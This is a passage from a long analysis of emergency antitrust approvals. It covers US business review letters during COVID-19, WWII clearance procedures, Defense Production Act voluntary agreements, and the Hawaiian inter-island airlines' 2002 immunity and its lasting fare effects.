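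World Law Group (2020) noted that this letter, unlike the first two, did not involve direct collaboration with the government. It shows that companies can get an expedited letter without an official sponsor. Neither of the European Commission's pandemic letters shows this. But the companies asked only to exchange information. None of the four letters lets competitors divide up customers or limit output without government direction.

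### What a letter leaves open

A business review letter does not stop anyone else from suing. Suppose a chain of nursing homes ran out of masks in April 2020 because the distributors had sent their stock to hospitals in a hotspot. The chain or a state attorney general could still have sued for treble damages. For deliveries that FEMA had directed, the distributors could have argued that they shared the government's immunity. Because that immunity comes from court decisions, not from the letter, a judge would have had to decide whether FEMA was actually directing and supervising them. If the distributors had arranged anything on a call without FEMA, they would probably have had to defend it under the rule of reason.

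The distributors seem to have recognised this problem. McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020) describes the further protections they were exploring under emergency legislation as "vital". One of those laws, the Defense Production Act, provides for voluntary agreements with a statutory defence.

The letter also covers only the conduct that the applicants described, and depends on their facts being accurate. The distributors' list ended with "other related activities" that federal agencies might direct, which gave them some room to adapt. The antibody makers had stated that anything beyond the exchange of information would fall outside the letter, so they had no such room. If they had gone on to agree whose antibody each factory would make, they would have had to request another letter or assess the legality themselves. Delrahim also warned the distributors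 that an expedited review is "necessarily less thorough" than an ordinary one, so the Department might be quicker to change its position when it learned more.

The Department publishes the request and its reply as soon as it has answered, and normally adds the supporting information within 30 days. Applicants can ask it to withhold documents, but they have to identify them, say for how long, and show good cause. The regulation also allows limits on disclosure in the national interest. Publication gives potential claimants the names of the participants and an outline of what they did. But it also let AmerisourceBergen and the pork producers build on the first letter, and it lets customers object while the cooperation continues, which might not be possible under Australia's emergency law.

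Even if the companies withdraw their request, the Department can keep what they have submitted and use it for "all governmental purposes", including investigating the companies.

### Whether companies can still use it

The joint statement is still on the Department's website, but it covers only requests related to COVID-19 and describes the procedure as temporary, so a fuel company facing a shortage in 2026 could not use the expedited procedure. The ordinary procedure under the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Section 50.6* remains available, and the Department updated its web page for that regulation on 22 September 2026.

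The regulation sets no minimum time for a review, so the Division could answer an urgent request within days. It could also announce a new expedited procedure without waiting for Congress. Companies cannot force it to do either. In 2020 the first letter came 22 days after the President declared the emergency, and the expedited procedure did not exist for the first half of that time.

The Department might also find it harder to answer quickly now. In 2020 it relied heavily, especially for the antibody makers, on guidelines on competitor collaborations that the agencies have since withdrawn. Companies working under a federal agency's direction would be less affected, because the reasoning about FEMA rests on court decisions. Companies with their own plans would have to base more of their argument on case law, which would delay them when speed matters most.

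## Forming a government-sponsored voluntary agreement in war or disaster

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises voluntary agreements, which give companies a defence to private suits that a business review letter does not. The government had no such agreement for medical supplies until 17 August 2020, 135 days after the medical distributors received their business review letter in April.

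During the Second World War, American officials approved industrial cooperation with far fewer formalities than they do now. Congress added most of the present steps later, partly because many people thought the war had made big companies too powerful.

### The clearance letters of 1941

In early 1941, before the United States entered the war, the Office of Production Management (OPM) was trying to move factories from civilian goods to weapons. It wanted the companies in each industry to advise it together and, in some cases, to cut civilian output together. Time magazine reported that manufacturers who tried to follow OPM's lead feared Thurman Arnold, the "trustbuster" who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

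On 29 April, Attorney General Robert Jackson sent identical letters to OPM and to the agency responsible for prices and civilian supply. The Justice Department lawyer Fowler Hamilton, in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, reproduced the text, which set up this procedure:

1. The defence agency decided whether it needed an industry committee. The committee had to represent the whole industry.
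2. The committee collected information and made recommendations. It could not set policy for the industry or put pressure on any company.
3. If the agency wanted companies to act, it first cleared the general plan with the Justice Department.
4. The agency then wrote to each company with a specific request, which its own general counsel had approved. It did not have to go back to the Justice Department for each one.

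The Justice Department promised not to prosecute companies that complied in good faith. It kept the right to seek a court order against a practice it considered harmful, but only if the companies continued it after a warning.

Officials used the procedure to reduce car production, save tin and rubber, share out rayon and arrange for aircraft makers to license each other's patents. A variant let small manufacturers pool their factories to bid for defence contracts that none of them could have won alone. The makers of household washing machines used this variant to switch to war work.

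Like business review letters, the letters did not bind private claimants. The Army's Ordnance Corps, which bought weapons and ammunition, recognised that the letters would not be a strong defence in court, according to *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a history that the consulting firm Analytic Sciences Corporation wrote for FEMA. Only Congress could provide full protection.

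In March 1942 the President also approved a procedure for postponing antitrust cases that would interfere with war production. If the Secretary of War or of the Navy stated in writing that a case would do so, the Attorney General had to postpone it unless he could persuade the President otherwise. Analytic Sciences Corporation cites an FTC economist who counted 33 postponed cases and two postponed investigations. The companies were supposed to face the charges later, but by then some witnesses would have died and others would have forgotten what happened.

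### Certificates under the 1942 Act

In June 1942 the U.S. Congress passed the Small Business Mobilization Act. Most of it was about getting war contracts for small factories, but section 12 let companies of any size obtain antitrust immunity. The chairman of the War Production Board, which had replaced OPM, could certify to the Attorney General that an act was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". Nobody could then prosecute or sue over it under the federal antitrust laws.

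The chairman had to consult the Attorney General first but did not need his consent. The companies needed a written request or approval from the chairman for their actions. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but only for future conduct, so companies remained protected for what they had already done in reliance on it. The Attorney General had to publish every certificate and report to Congress at least once every 120 days. He could withhold the details of a plan unless he thought the public interest required publishing them.

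A single certificate could cover a whole programme of cooperation. The Ordnance Corps asked for one to cover its "integration committees", in which manufacturers of the same weapon solved production problems together. The first, formed in March 1942, brought together the seven main contractors for carbines, a type of light rifle. Each contractor needed only a little alloy steel, but the mills would not take small orders, so some factories had too much steel while others had none. The committee responded by pooling the orders. Another committee, for field howitzers, counted the unfinished gun barrels in every factory and decided who should get the next ones.

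In June 1943 the Ordnance Corps had 131 committees through which competitors shared out their supplies, 75 of them for ammunition. In peacetime, this kind of sharing could amount to a cartel. When the war in Europe ended, the remaining 82 committees coordinated more than 1,500 contractors and 10,000 subcontractors.

The Army's official history describes the committees as a great success, and the general in charge of ordnance credited them with thousands of extra weapons. Both accounts come from the committees' sponsors, and nobody could observe how much the same factories would have produced without the committees. But the steel example is convincing because no single manufacturer could have solved that problem.

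In April 1943 the War Production Board's general counsel warned its staff that companies could still face prosecution if officials used industry committees improperly. The Board had around 500 advisory committees by then. It sent minutes or transcripts of their meetings to every company in the industry, including those without a seat, which made it harder for members to use a committee against smaller rivals.

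Section 12 was due to lapse six months after the war, unless Congress or the President ended it sooner. Congress repealed it on 25 July 1947, according to the U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012). The original text provided that expiry would not expose companies to suits over what they had done while the section was in force. Analytic Sciences Corporation reports no post-war prosecutions comparable to those after the First World War.

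The political reaction was less favourable. Tom Clark, an assistant attorney general, cited figures given to Congress that 100 corporations, which had accounted for 30 per cent of manufacturing output, held 70 per cent of war and essential civilian contracts two and a half years later. The two percentages measure different things, and nobody specifically blamed the committees. The Army would probably have given most of its orders to large companies anyway. Even so, small business advocates wanted tighter control of contacts between big companies and officials next time.

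### From immunity to a defence

The next mobilisation began in 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The first draft of what became section 708 closely resembled the wartime law, and there was little opposition in Congress to letting companies cooperate. The main argument was over whether the government should have to consult the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Senator John Bricker thought a second consultation would be "needlessly encumbering", but the requirement stayed in the final Act. The Attorney General also gained the power to refuse an agreement.

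Even with these additions, the procedure was quick enough to be used often. The government had 24 voluntary agreements within a year and eventually more than 70. The existing manufacturer of the B-47 bomber taught two new manufacturers how to build it. Warehouse owners in three cities guaranteed space for military goods. Steel producers agreed to notify the government before raising certain prices, and banks agreed to discourage lending for nonessential purposes. An approved agreement gave its participants immunity.

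In 1955 Congress barred new agreements unless they concerned defence production, a restriction it later relaxed. By the mid-1960s the programme was almost inactive. The biggest change came in 1975, when Congress wrote many of the administrative safeguards into the statute, added new ones and replaced immunity with a defence that participants have to prove.

### The procedure under section 708

Companies cannot start this procedure themselves, although they can lobby an agency to do it. The main steps are as follows.

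1. An official to whom the President has delegated the power finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The official must hold a post that requires Senate confirmation.
2. At least ten days before discussing an agreement with companies, the official consults the Attorney General and the FTC. The Attorney General must approve the discussions.
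3. The sponsoring agency works under published rules for developing and carrying out agreements. The Attorney General must have approved these rules, and the public must have had a chance to comment on them. FEMA already has a set.
4. The agency announces each meeting to develop the agreement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days in advance.
5. A government official chairs the meeting, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. Members of the public can attend too, unless the discussion falls within a legal exception, for example because it involves classified information or trade secrets. Anyone interested can send written comments.
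6. The agency keeps a verbatim transcript and sends it to the Attorney General and the FTC. The public can read it, except for protected material.
7. The sponsor approves the finished agreement, certifies in writing that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
8. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not be achieved without an agreement. The finding is published in the Federal Register.

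The threshold in the first step is low because the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires only that conditions "may" pose a threat, and the Act's definition of national defence includes preparing for disasters and protecting critical infrastructure. No other agency can question the finding, according to Analytic Sciences Corporation's *Affordable Strategies to Improve Industrial Responsiveness* (1987), the last volume of the study for FEMA.

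An agreement is most likely to fail at the eighth step. The Attorney General cannot reject it over doubts that the country needs more masks or missiles, but can reject it if the companies could supply them under a narrower agreement. Suppose six manufacturers want to share their production schedules and divide up the hospitals they supply. If sharing schedules would be enough to end the shortage, they will have to give up dividing up the hospitals.

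The waiting periods in the second and fourth steps could take more than two weeks before the first drafting meeting, and the Act does not limit how long the later reviews can take. Agencies have also lengthened the process through their own rules. The 1987 study listed procedures in those rules that the Act did not require, and recommended that FEMA revise its instructions. An agency can therefore shorten the process by changing its own rules, without waiting for Congress.

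Participants keep records of what they do under the agreement, and the Attorney General and the FTC monitor them. An agreement expires after five years. If the need continues, the agency has to obtain the approvals again.

### The agreement and the plan of action

A voluntary agreement usually defines who can take part, what problem they are addressing and how the government will supervise them. A plan of action is a documented method that participants in an existing agreement adopt to carry it out. For example, an agreement might allow manufacturers and distributors to cooperate on medical supplies in a pandemic, while a plan of action under it would cover protective equipment and set up a subcommittee to decide where gloves should go.

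The sponsor and the Attorney General must approve both the framework agreement and any plan made under it. Companies that have only a framework agreement may therefore need a second round of meetings and findings before they can do anything useful, but they can add a plan for a new problem without renegotiating the membership and general rules. An agency that hopes to act within days should have at least one plan ready, and preferably approved, along with the agreement.

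Many useful discussions do not require a voluntary agreement. Companies can advise an agency on likely shortages and bottlenecks through an ordinary advisory committee, provided they do not agree on what each of them will do. Analytic Sciences Corporation recommended using advisory committees wherever possible and reserving voluntary agreements for conduct with a real antitrust risk.

The President can also use Title I of the Act to require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). A company that is required to fill a hospital's order first does not conspire with its competitors by complying. But government orders work best when officials know what to ask for, and in a new emergency companies often know more than officials about where the spare capacity is.

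### What the defence covers

Under the U.S. Code, the Act creates no immunity or antitrust defence except where section 708 expressly does so. The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It covers the negotiations as well as the agreement, so companies have some protection starting with the first official meeting.

The participant must prove that its conduct fell within the approved agreement or plan, and that it complied with the terms, the Act and the rules. The government must also have authorised the arrangement and actively supervised it. But the participant still loses if the claimant shows that the participant acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

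Suppose two glove manufacturers agree under an approved plan to send their stock to hospitals in Ohio, and a clinic in Indiana sues them. They should have a defence if the agreement was within the plan and they followed the rules. The defence would not cover a separate agreement between their sales managers to stop taking new customers, made on a call that no official knew about, even if it helped get gloves to Ohio.

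The clinic might also have a contract for the gloves. Section 708 gives participants a defence to a breach of contract claim if carrying out an approved agreement or plan in an emergency was the main cause of the breach. None of the letters or exemptions described earlier offers this defence. It could matter as much as the antitrust defence to a distributor that has to leave its regular customers' orders unfilled.

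According to the 1987 study, a prosecution would still be extremely difficult to win, so the loss of immunity in 1975 might have little practical effect on the risk of criminal charges. It has more effect on private suits, which immunity would have stopped at the start. The study warned that the weaker protection and the disclosure rules could discourage companies from joining.

### Oil companies and the Suez crisis

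When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956, the government could build on a voluntary agreement on foreign oil supplies from the early 1950s. By 10 August, while ships were still using the canal, it had a plan of action. The plan created the Middle East Emergency Committee, through which American oil companies could coordinate if supplies to Europe failed.

Supplies failed at the beginning of November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt and the canal closed. Hansard's *Oil supplies* records a minister telling the British parliament that on 30 November the government amended the plan and its mobilisation director asked for fifteen oil companies to be authorised to coordinate their efforts. The Attorney General approved the amended plan on 3 December.

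Europe had been without the canal for about a month when the Attorney General gave his approval. The delay was due more to diplomacy than to the legal procedure. President Eisenhower was withholding help with oil until Britain and France agreed to withdraw their troops from Egypt, and Britain announced its withdrawal on the day of the approval. A government sponsor can delay a voluntary agreement to put pressure on other governments, and companies that are ready to start have to wait.

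The committee dealt first with a British group, then with one run by Britain, France and the Netherlands, and then with one organised by about sixteen European governments through the body that later became the OECD. Finlay noted in *Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department*, an account written at Standard Oil of New Jersey in 1967, that the official in charge of the agreement approved the committee's activities in each case. This approval brought the committee's dealings with foreign companies within the American antitrust protection, but it could not protect anyone under European law.

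The results looked good in Europe, where the oil kept flowing, but worse to many Americans. U.S. crude oil prices rose by about 35 cents a barrel in January 1957, while the largest companies were meeting to discuss supply. The Senate's antitrust subcommittee and another committee held joint hearings on the oil lift. The published record, *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957), includes documents on the emergency committee and oil prices. In 1958 prosecutors charged 29 oil companies with conspiring to raise prices, but a judge acquitted them in 1960.

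The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove a conspiracy. A shortage raises prices even if nobody conspires, and demand for American oil had suddenly risen across the Atlantic. But the public is hard to reassure about prices when rivals have been meeting regularly, and the companies had to defend themselves for years after the emergency ended.

The government kept the arrangement available. Time described a later meeting at which 25 representatives of 15 oil companies prepared to revive it in case an Arab country's oilfields shut down. In 1967, during another Middle East crisis, Finlay asked the Interior Department to insist on using the same standing committee. His company's lawyers saw no other way to get antitrust protection without new legislation. The State and Interior Departments meanwhile rejected a proposal for a joint committee of American and British companies because they feared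 that other European governments would find out and suspect a private deal.

### The separate regime for sharing oil

After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States and other importing countries created the International Energy Program to share oil in a serious shortage. The governments needed the oil companies' help because the companies owned or chartered many of the tankers and knew where the cargoes were. In the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, Congress gave the companies a separate procedure for forming voluntary agreements.

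The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* sets the only procedure for agreements that carry out the programme's emergency measures, and is their only source of antitrust protection. The Energy Secretary sets the rules with the Attorney General's approval, after both have consulted the FTC and the Secretary of State. A standing advisory board of oil companies meets under these rules between emergencies, so the companies and officials already know each other and the procedure when supplies fail.

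The special regime covers only one kind of emergency response. The 1975 legislation seems to have left no room for new international oil agreements outside the programme, so the government could not repeat its approach from the Suez crisis. In a disruption like the one in 2026, American companies could use the regime to help with measures the member countries had agreed on. But if they wanted to divide deliveries among American towns for purely domestic reasons, they would need section 708 or another route.

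### The pandemic agreement of 2020

FEMA held a public meeting on a draft agreement for medical supplies in May 2020, about two months after the President declared a national emergency. The agreement took effect on 17 August. According to FEMA, it let the government work with manufacturers, distributors and industry representatives on the supplies needed in a pandemic. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed on 7 December.

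Companies waited 157 days from the emergency declaration for an agreement and 269 days for a plan under it. The worst shortage of masks and gowns was in the spring. By December it was more useful to work on preventing another one, and the plan's title referred to a national strategy for making, allocating and distributing the equipment.

The agreement became easier to use once its general rules and participants were in place, because the government could then add several products at once. In May 2021 FEMA completed four more plans, for test kits, medicines, medical devices and medical gases, and in October it completed a sixth, for healthcare supply chains. New plans were still not quick, since even the May group came nine months after the agreement.

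The agreement came late, but the distributors had already done the most urgent work under their business review letter, which gave them weaker protection. This is a reason to combine the two procedures, using a letter for the first weeks and a voluntary agreement for the longer term.

The agreement was due to expire in August 2025. Letting it lapse would save some staff time and meetings, but would mean negotiating again at the start of the next pandemic. Renewing it seems much better, given how long the first version took.

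### Nuclear fuel and the Act's current status

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies on the supply of reactor fuel, for which the United States depended partly on imports. In August the Department announced an agreement and invited companies to join a consortium.

The government thus took about three months to set up a new agreement when it had a presidential order, a willing industry and no concurrent shortage to manage. This may be close to the fastest that a new agreement can be formed under section 708 with present practice. The agreement also uses the procedure for its original purpose, expanding production capacity before a crisis, and a three-month wait is not a serious obstacle to that.

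Companies considering section 708 should check which parts of the Act are in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Congress had exempted section 708 from that deadline, and the section was still in the U.S. Code on 28 February 2026. The definition that extends national defence to disasters and critical infrastructure was not exempt. If Congress let that definition lapse, an agency could still confidently sponsor an agreement on missiles, but would have a weaker legal basis for one on masks.

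### Preparing an agreement before the emergency

| Arrangement | Existing framework | Starting point | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, first plan of action | Yes | Egypt nationalises the canal | 15 days |
| Suez, amended plan | Yes | Canal closes | About one month |
| Pandemic agreement | No | National emergency declaration | 157 days |
| Pandemic, first plan of action | No | National emergency declaration | 269 days |
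| Nuclear fuel agreement | No | Presidential order | About three months |

These cases are too few and too different to measure the benefit of preparation precisely, and the law required fewer steps in 1956 than in 2020. But the pattern fits a 1987 warning by Analytic Sciences Corporation that the government might be unable to use voluntary agreements in a fast-moving emergency unless it had set them up beforehand. The company was writing for the agency whose programme it wanted to expand, so it was likely to favour planning, but the pandemic later supported its warning.

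One recommendation is that the government approve "standby" voluntary agreements in peacetime and activate them when necessary. The Act does not mention standby agreements, but nothing in it seems to prevent them, since an agency need only find that conditions may threaten preparedness. The oil agreement worked this way for years. Shipping companies also had an agreement, dating from the Korean War, to provide tankers for military cargoes, and it was still in effect in 1985.

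Preparing an agreement before an emergency has drawbacks. Officials must spend time on an agreement that companies may never use, and renew it every five years. Regular meetings also help competitors get to know each other well, which worries antitrust enforcers. And the agreement may not suit the emergency that occurs. For example, a plan for a ventilator shortage would be little help if the next disease did not affect the lungs.

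These arrangements generally have to exist before an emergency, with the Second World War as the main exception. The War Production Board could create new committees quickly because its chairman needed only to consult the Attorney General and sign a certificate. Analytic Sciences Corporation concluded in 1985 that Congress would have to change section 708 if an emergency required many agreements at short notice. Congress passed a new law within months of Pearl Harbor, but companies cannot count on it to act that quickly again.

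Under the present Act, the voluntary agreement mechanism is fast only if the government has done most of the work in advance and officials are willing to use it. Companies in an industry that can foresee needing to coordinate should therefore find a sponsoring agency now, get an agreement approved, and agree on at least one plan of action for the most likely emergency. They should also rehearse calling a meeting at short notice, with the right officials present and someone making a transcript. If the emergency has already begun and there is no agreement, they should request a business review letter for the first few weeks and start on the voluntary agreement at the same time.

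## How emergency approvals go wrong

Governments put expiry dates on most emergency approvals, partly to limit the harm from mistaken ones. This did not work in Hawaii, where two airlines received a year's immunity from US antitrust law after the September 2001 attacks and fares stayed high for more than two years after the immunity ended.

### The Hawaiian airlines' agreement

Aloha and Hawaiian had flown between the islands for over 50 years and carried more than 95 per cent of the passengers on those routes. There was no regular ferry. Both airlines had been losing money since 1999, and they lost more after the attacks. They tried to merge, but the talks collapsed in March 2002.

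They then turned to a law Congress had passed in November 2001, which allowed the Department of Transportation to give antitrust immunity to airlines flying within a single state. The governor had to declare that the airlines' agreement was necessary to keep the service available, and the department had to find that the state had extraordinary transport needs and that approval was in the public interest.

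The airlines applied on 31 July 2002 and received immunity on 30 September, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Order Approving Agreement and Granting Antitrust Immunity* (2002). The immunity lasted until 1 October 2003 and covered flights among the Honolulu, Kahului, Lihue, Kona and Hilo airports. Each month the airlines would agree on the total capacity they would offer, measured as seats multiplied by miles flown, and each supply half. They could not agree on fares or on the timetables of individual routes, and each existing route had to keep service from at least one of them.

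The agreement also discouraged the two airlines from competing for passengers. An airline that carried more than half of the traffic had to pay the other for the excess, at 10 cents per passenger per mile. The rate rose to as much as 40 cents if the airline had also offered more than its share of seats. *Collusive Duopoly* (Blair, Mak and Bonham, 2007) calculates that at the 30-cent rate, one extra passenger on the 216-mile flight from Honolulu to Hilo would cost the airline US$64.80, when the lowest one-way fare was US$69. An airline that cut its fares to fill empty seats could therefore lose nearly everything the new passengers paid.

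The US Department of Justice urged rejection. Its *Comments of the Department of Justice* (2002) predicted higher fares and poorer service, and warned that these effects might continue after the immunity ended, because the airlines would have found a more profitable arrangement and could watch and respond to each other. The airlines replied that the agreement "will not increase costs or fares". The Department of Transportation shared some of the concerns but approved the agreement. It required monthly reports on fares and traffic on each route, and kept the power to revoke the immunity at any time without a hearing.

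### What happened to fares

Economists rarely have data on how rivals behave after they stop coordinating, but in this case they did. Kamita (2010), in *Analyzing the Effects of Temporary Antitrust Immunity*, found that fares on the inter-island routes rose while the airlines were coordinating and stayed high until a new competitor arrived. In an earlier draft, cited by Blair and colleagues, she estimated that the airlines cut capacity by about 18 per cent during the immunity, on top of their earlier cuts.

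Blair and colleagues used a different measure, a federal index of the fares passengers paid on trips from each airport. They compared four Hawaiian airports with the US average and with six other holiday destinations, to allow for changes that affected airlines everywhere. The index did not cover Hilo. The table shows the year-over-year change in fourth-quarter fares.

| Origin | 2001 to 2002 (before) | 2002 to 2003 (immunity) | 2003 to 2004 (after) |
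|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | +4.0% | +10.1% | +4.1% |
| Kahului | +1.5% | +20.9% | +2.0% |
| Kona | +3.5% | +26.4% | +4.8% |
| Lihue | −0.1% | +22.8% | +6.4% |
| US average | +1.8% | +1.7% | −4.1% |
| Six holiday destinations | −3.3% to +8.9% | −3.3% to +0.9% | −5.7% to +2.6% |

The airlines first met to set capacity in late October 2002 and hoped to reach an agreement by December, so the last quarter of 2002 is a reasonable starting point. The figures probably understate the increase on inter-island flights because the index also includes flights out of Hawaii, on which the airlines still faced competition. Those flights carried about half of Honolulu's passengers, which may be why the index rose least there. Higher demand does not explain the increase, since the number of inter-island passengers at the five main airports fell by 9 per cent in 2003.

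Passengers also lost some early and late flights and the discount coupons residents had used for over 30 years. Hawaiian announced in January 2003 that it would stop selling the coupons, and Aloha did the same a day later.

Fares did not return to their old level when the immunity expired. The new competitor, an airline called go!, started flying two years and eight months later, in June 2006. It offered introductory fares of US$39 one way and cut them to US$19 just before its first flight. Hawaiian matched the lower fare, and Aloha gave away 1,000 round trips. Hawaiian and Aloha had told the Department of Transportation in 2002 that a new airline could easily enter the market and would keep their fares down, but both went to court against go! when it entered.

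### What the Hawaiian evidence cannot show

Nobody can observe what fares would have been without the immunity. Blair and colleagues accept that the airlines would probably have cut some capacity and raised some fares anyway, but they cannot say how much. The loss of the coupons is also hard to interpret. Kamita's draft attributed much of the rise in fares after the 2001 attacks to that loss. Better computer systems were already making it easier for airlines to vary fares with demand, so the two airlines might each have decided independently to drop coupons. However, they did so a day apart while they were coordinating capacity, which looks less like coincidence.

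The evidence that the airlines continued to coordinate after October 2003 is indirect. Fares fell when go! arrived, but an airline selling seats for US$19 would have pushed fares down even if the other two had not been colluding. The two airlines' market shares also moved further apart after the immunity ended. Each airline's share was on average 1.4 percentage points from 50% in the first nine months of 2003, and 3.2 points from 50% in the last three. They seem to have stopped balancing their traffic while keeping their fares high.

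The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had opposed the agreement, published Kamita's draft as a discussion paper, so it is useful that Blair and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different data. But both studies concern the same two companies, and cooperation between airlines does not always raise prices. *Firms’ Markup, Cost, and Price Changes When Policymakers Permit Collusion* (2019) found that forming the oneworld airline alliance without antitrust immunity had no statistically significant effect on its members' markups. Partners in a global alliance often fly connecting routes, whereas Aloha and Hawaiian flew the same routes.

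Kamita concluded that policymakers should view even temporary immunity with "great skepticism", particularly in markets where companies can already coordinate easily. That qualification matters because Hawaii had two companies of similar size selling the same product at fares each could see, while most emergency agreements involve more than two companies.

### Cooperation that outlasts its permission

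Companies can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the others to respond quickly to a price cut. This is called tacit collusion, and the Sherman Act does not forbid it because there is no agreement to prosecute.

Suppose two companies each earn US$5 million a month at high prices. If one cuts its prices, it earns US$9 million a month until the other notices and does the same, after which each earns US$2 million a month. If the other responds after one month, the first company gains US$4 million and then loses US$3 million every month compared with keeping prices high, so it is worse off by the end of the third month. If the other takes six months to respond, the first company gains US$24 million before the losses start, so cutting prices is much more tempting.

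Lawful cooperation can help companies respond faster to a rival's price cut. Companies that have planned deliveries together know each other's capacity and perhaps their main customers, so they can tell more easily whether a rival has cut its prices or demand has fallen. They have also seen how the others react. In Hawaii, the airlines certified their capacity and traffic to each other every month for up to a year. They still had this information when the immunity expired, though it loses value as costs and capacity change. Ormosi and Stephan raised the same concern about British supermarkets, which would learn new things about one another, in *The dangers of allowing greater coordination between competitors during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020).

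Before approving an agreement, a regulator can assess the risk of tacit collusion, which is easier where there are few companies, their products are the same and everyone can see the prices. Petrol fits that description quite well, but the antibody makers of 2020 fitted it less well because their products differed. After the approval ends, the main warning sign is prices staying high even though supply has recovered and costs have fallen.

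One remedy is to have an independent firm collect the sensitive figures, as the European Commission asked the drug makers to do. This takes time to arrange, and combined totals may not be detailed enough to plan deliveries. Another remedy is to exclude markets where the applicants are each other's main rivals. The US Department of Justice pointed out that the Department of Transportation had excluded the Chicago–Frankfurt and Washington–Frankfurt routes from the immunity it gave the alliance between United and Lufthansa. In Hawaii, such an exclusion would have left almost nothing to approve, which may have been the right result. In a fuel shortage, however, towns with only two suppliers may most need those suppliers to coordinate.

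Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. The Department of Transportation received fare reports every month, but no state or federal official tried to revoke the immunity. A regulator could set a limit in advance on how far prices may rise compared with similar markets elsewhere. If prices passed that limit, the approval would lapse unless the companies could justify the increase. This would give companies less certainty, and the approval might lapse at a bad moment if their costs jumped. The regulator could also require price reports for a year or two after the approval ends. It could not punish tacit collusion, but it could publish the figures, which might attract a competitor sooner.

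### Approving too much

With little time to consult, a regulator hears mainly from the companies that want the approval. The Hawaiian airlines gave the governor a draft of the declaration they needed him to sign. The US Department of Justice understood that the airlines supported it only with a one-page letter from their chief executives. The governor carefully attributed several statements to the airlines, but they omitted the attributions when they quoted him in their application.

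The airlines maintained that the governor had plenty of other information. But the US Department of Transportation decided that the law did not authorise it to investigate the facts in his declaration, and accepted the declaration as a critical factor in its decision. So two public authorities acted on the airlines' claim that service was at risk, with little independent checking.

More consultation would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The Department of Transportation took comments for about three weeks, and the Justice Department and a small commuter airline, Pacific Wings, both objected. The Department of Transportation still approved the agreement because it had no "factual basis to find" that harm to consumers was inevitable. Inevitable harm is very hard for an objector to prove in advance, while the airlines did not have to prove that either of them would otherwise stop flying.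 After the immunity expired, Hawaiian's chief executive said that both airlines would have had to reduce flights even without it.

The application itself contained warning signs. The airlines' losses had begun two years before the emergency. The airlines argued that they could not raise fares because most inter-island travel was discretionary, but their case for immunity depended on that travel being essential. They also claimed that a third airline could easily enter a market that they said could barely support two.

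A regulator short of time can telephone a few large customers and the smallest competitors, or ask another agency to argue against approval. It can also require the applicants to show why acting together is better than acting separately. The ACCC refused the Australian health insurers on this point. These checks might take a day or two. They matter most if the regulator plans to keep the authorisation secret, as the 2026 Australian law allows.

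### Comparing a wrong approval with a wrong delay

Whether a few days of checking are worthwhile depends on the costs of delaying a useful plan and of approving a harmful one. Suppose a group of fuel companies asks to divide up deliveries during a shortage. The regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plan is useful, in which case each day without it costs the public A$2 million. Otherwise the plan is harmful, and each day with it costs A$3 million. After 30 days the regulator will know which it is, and can approve a useful plan or stop a harmful one. These figures are invented.

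Wrongly approving the plan for 30 days would cost A$90 million, and wrongly delaying it for 30 days would cost A$60 million. The plan has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, so the expected cost of approving at once is 20 per cent of A$90 million, or A$18 million, while the expected cost of waiting is 80 per cent of A$60 million, or A$48 million. The regulator should therefore approve the plan. More generally, if *H* is the cost of a wrong approval and *D* is the cost of a wrong delay, the regulator should approve as long as the chance that the plan is harmful is below *D* / (*D* + *H*), which is 40 per cent here.

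The answer changes if the harm continues after the regulator withdraws its approval. Suppose the companies would also learn from a harmful plan how to keep prices high for another two years, at a cost of A$500,000 a day. This adds A$365 million to the cost of a wrong approval, so the regulator should now approve only if the chance of harm is below about 12 per cent. In this case it should wait. But delay can also do irreversible harm. If it would leave farmers without diesel at harvest time and cause them to lose crops worth A$400 million, the regulator should approve after all.

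| Assumption | Expected cost of approving now | Expected cost of waiting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All harm stops when the mistake is corrected | A$18 million | A$48 million |
| A harmful plan also raises prices for two more years | A$91 million | A$48 million |
| As above, and waiting also loses the harvest if the plan is useful | A$91 million | A$368 million |

In the second case, safeguards may be better than either choice. Suppose it takes three days to find an independent firm to handle the companies' figures, and using one would prevent four-fifths of the lasting harm. The expected cost of approving the plan with this safeguard would be about A$36 million, including the three-day delay.

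The second case also shows why it matters whom the regulator has heard from. If the applicants persuade it that the chance of harm is only 10 per cent, approving now appears to cost A$45.5 million and waiting A$54 million, so it will approve a plan that it should have delayed. Two days of telephone calls to independent distributors would have an expected cost of about A$3 million, and would be worth making if they corrected that mistake. They would not be worth making in the first case, because the regulator would approve the plan at either probability.

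### Approving too little or too late

The Hawaiian immunity also came late, more than a year after the attacks, when traffic was beginning to recover. By then, the agreement was of little use as emergency relief, but it could still raise fares. The department's review took only 61 days, and much of the earlier delay came from the failed merger.

Emergency approvals can come too late, as the American plan of action for protective equipment did in 2020. One sign of this is an application that describes a shortage that has since eased. The regulator can ask applicants to update the facts on the day it decides, then shorten or refuse the approval if the need has passed. However, companies may then lose protection they would want if the shortage returned.

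Approving too little is harder to detect because the useful agreements never happen. Companies may not bother to ask for a letter that leaves them open to private suits. *EU law in the time of COVID* noted this weakness in the European authorities' 2020 promises.

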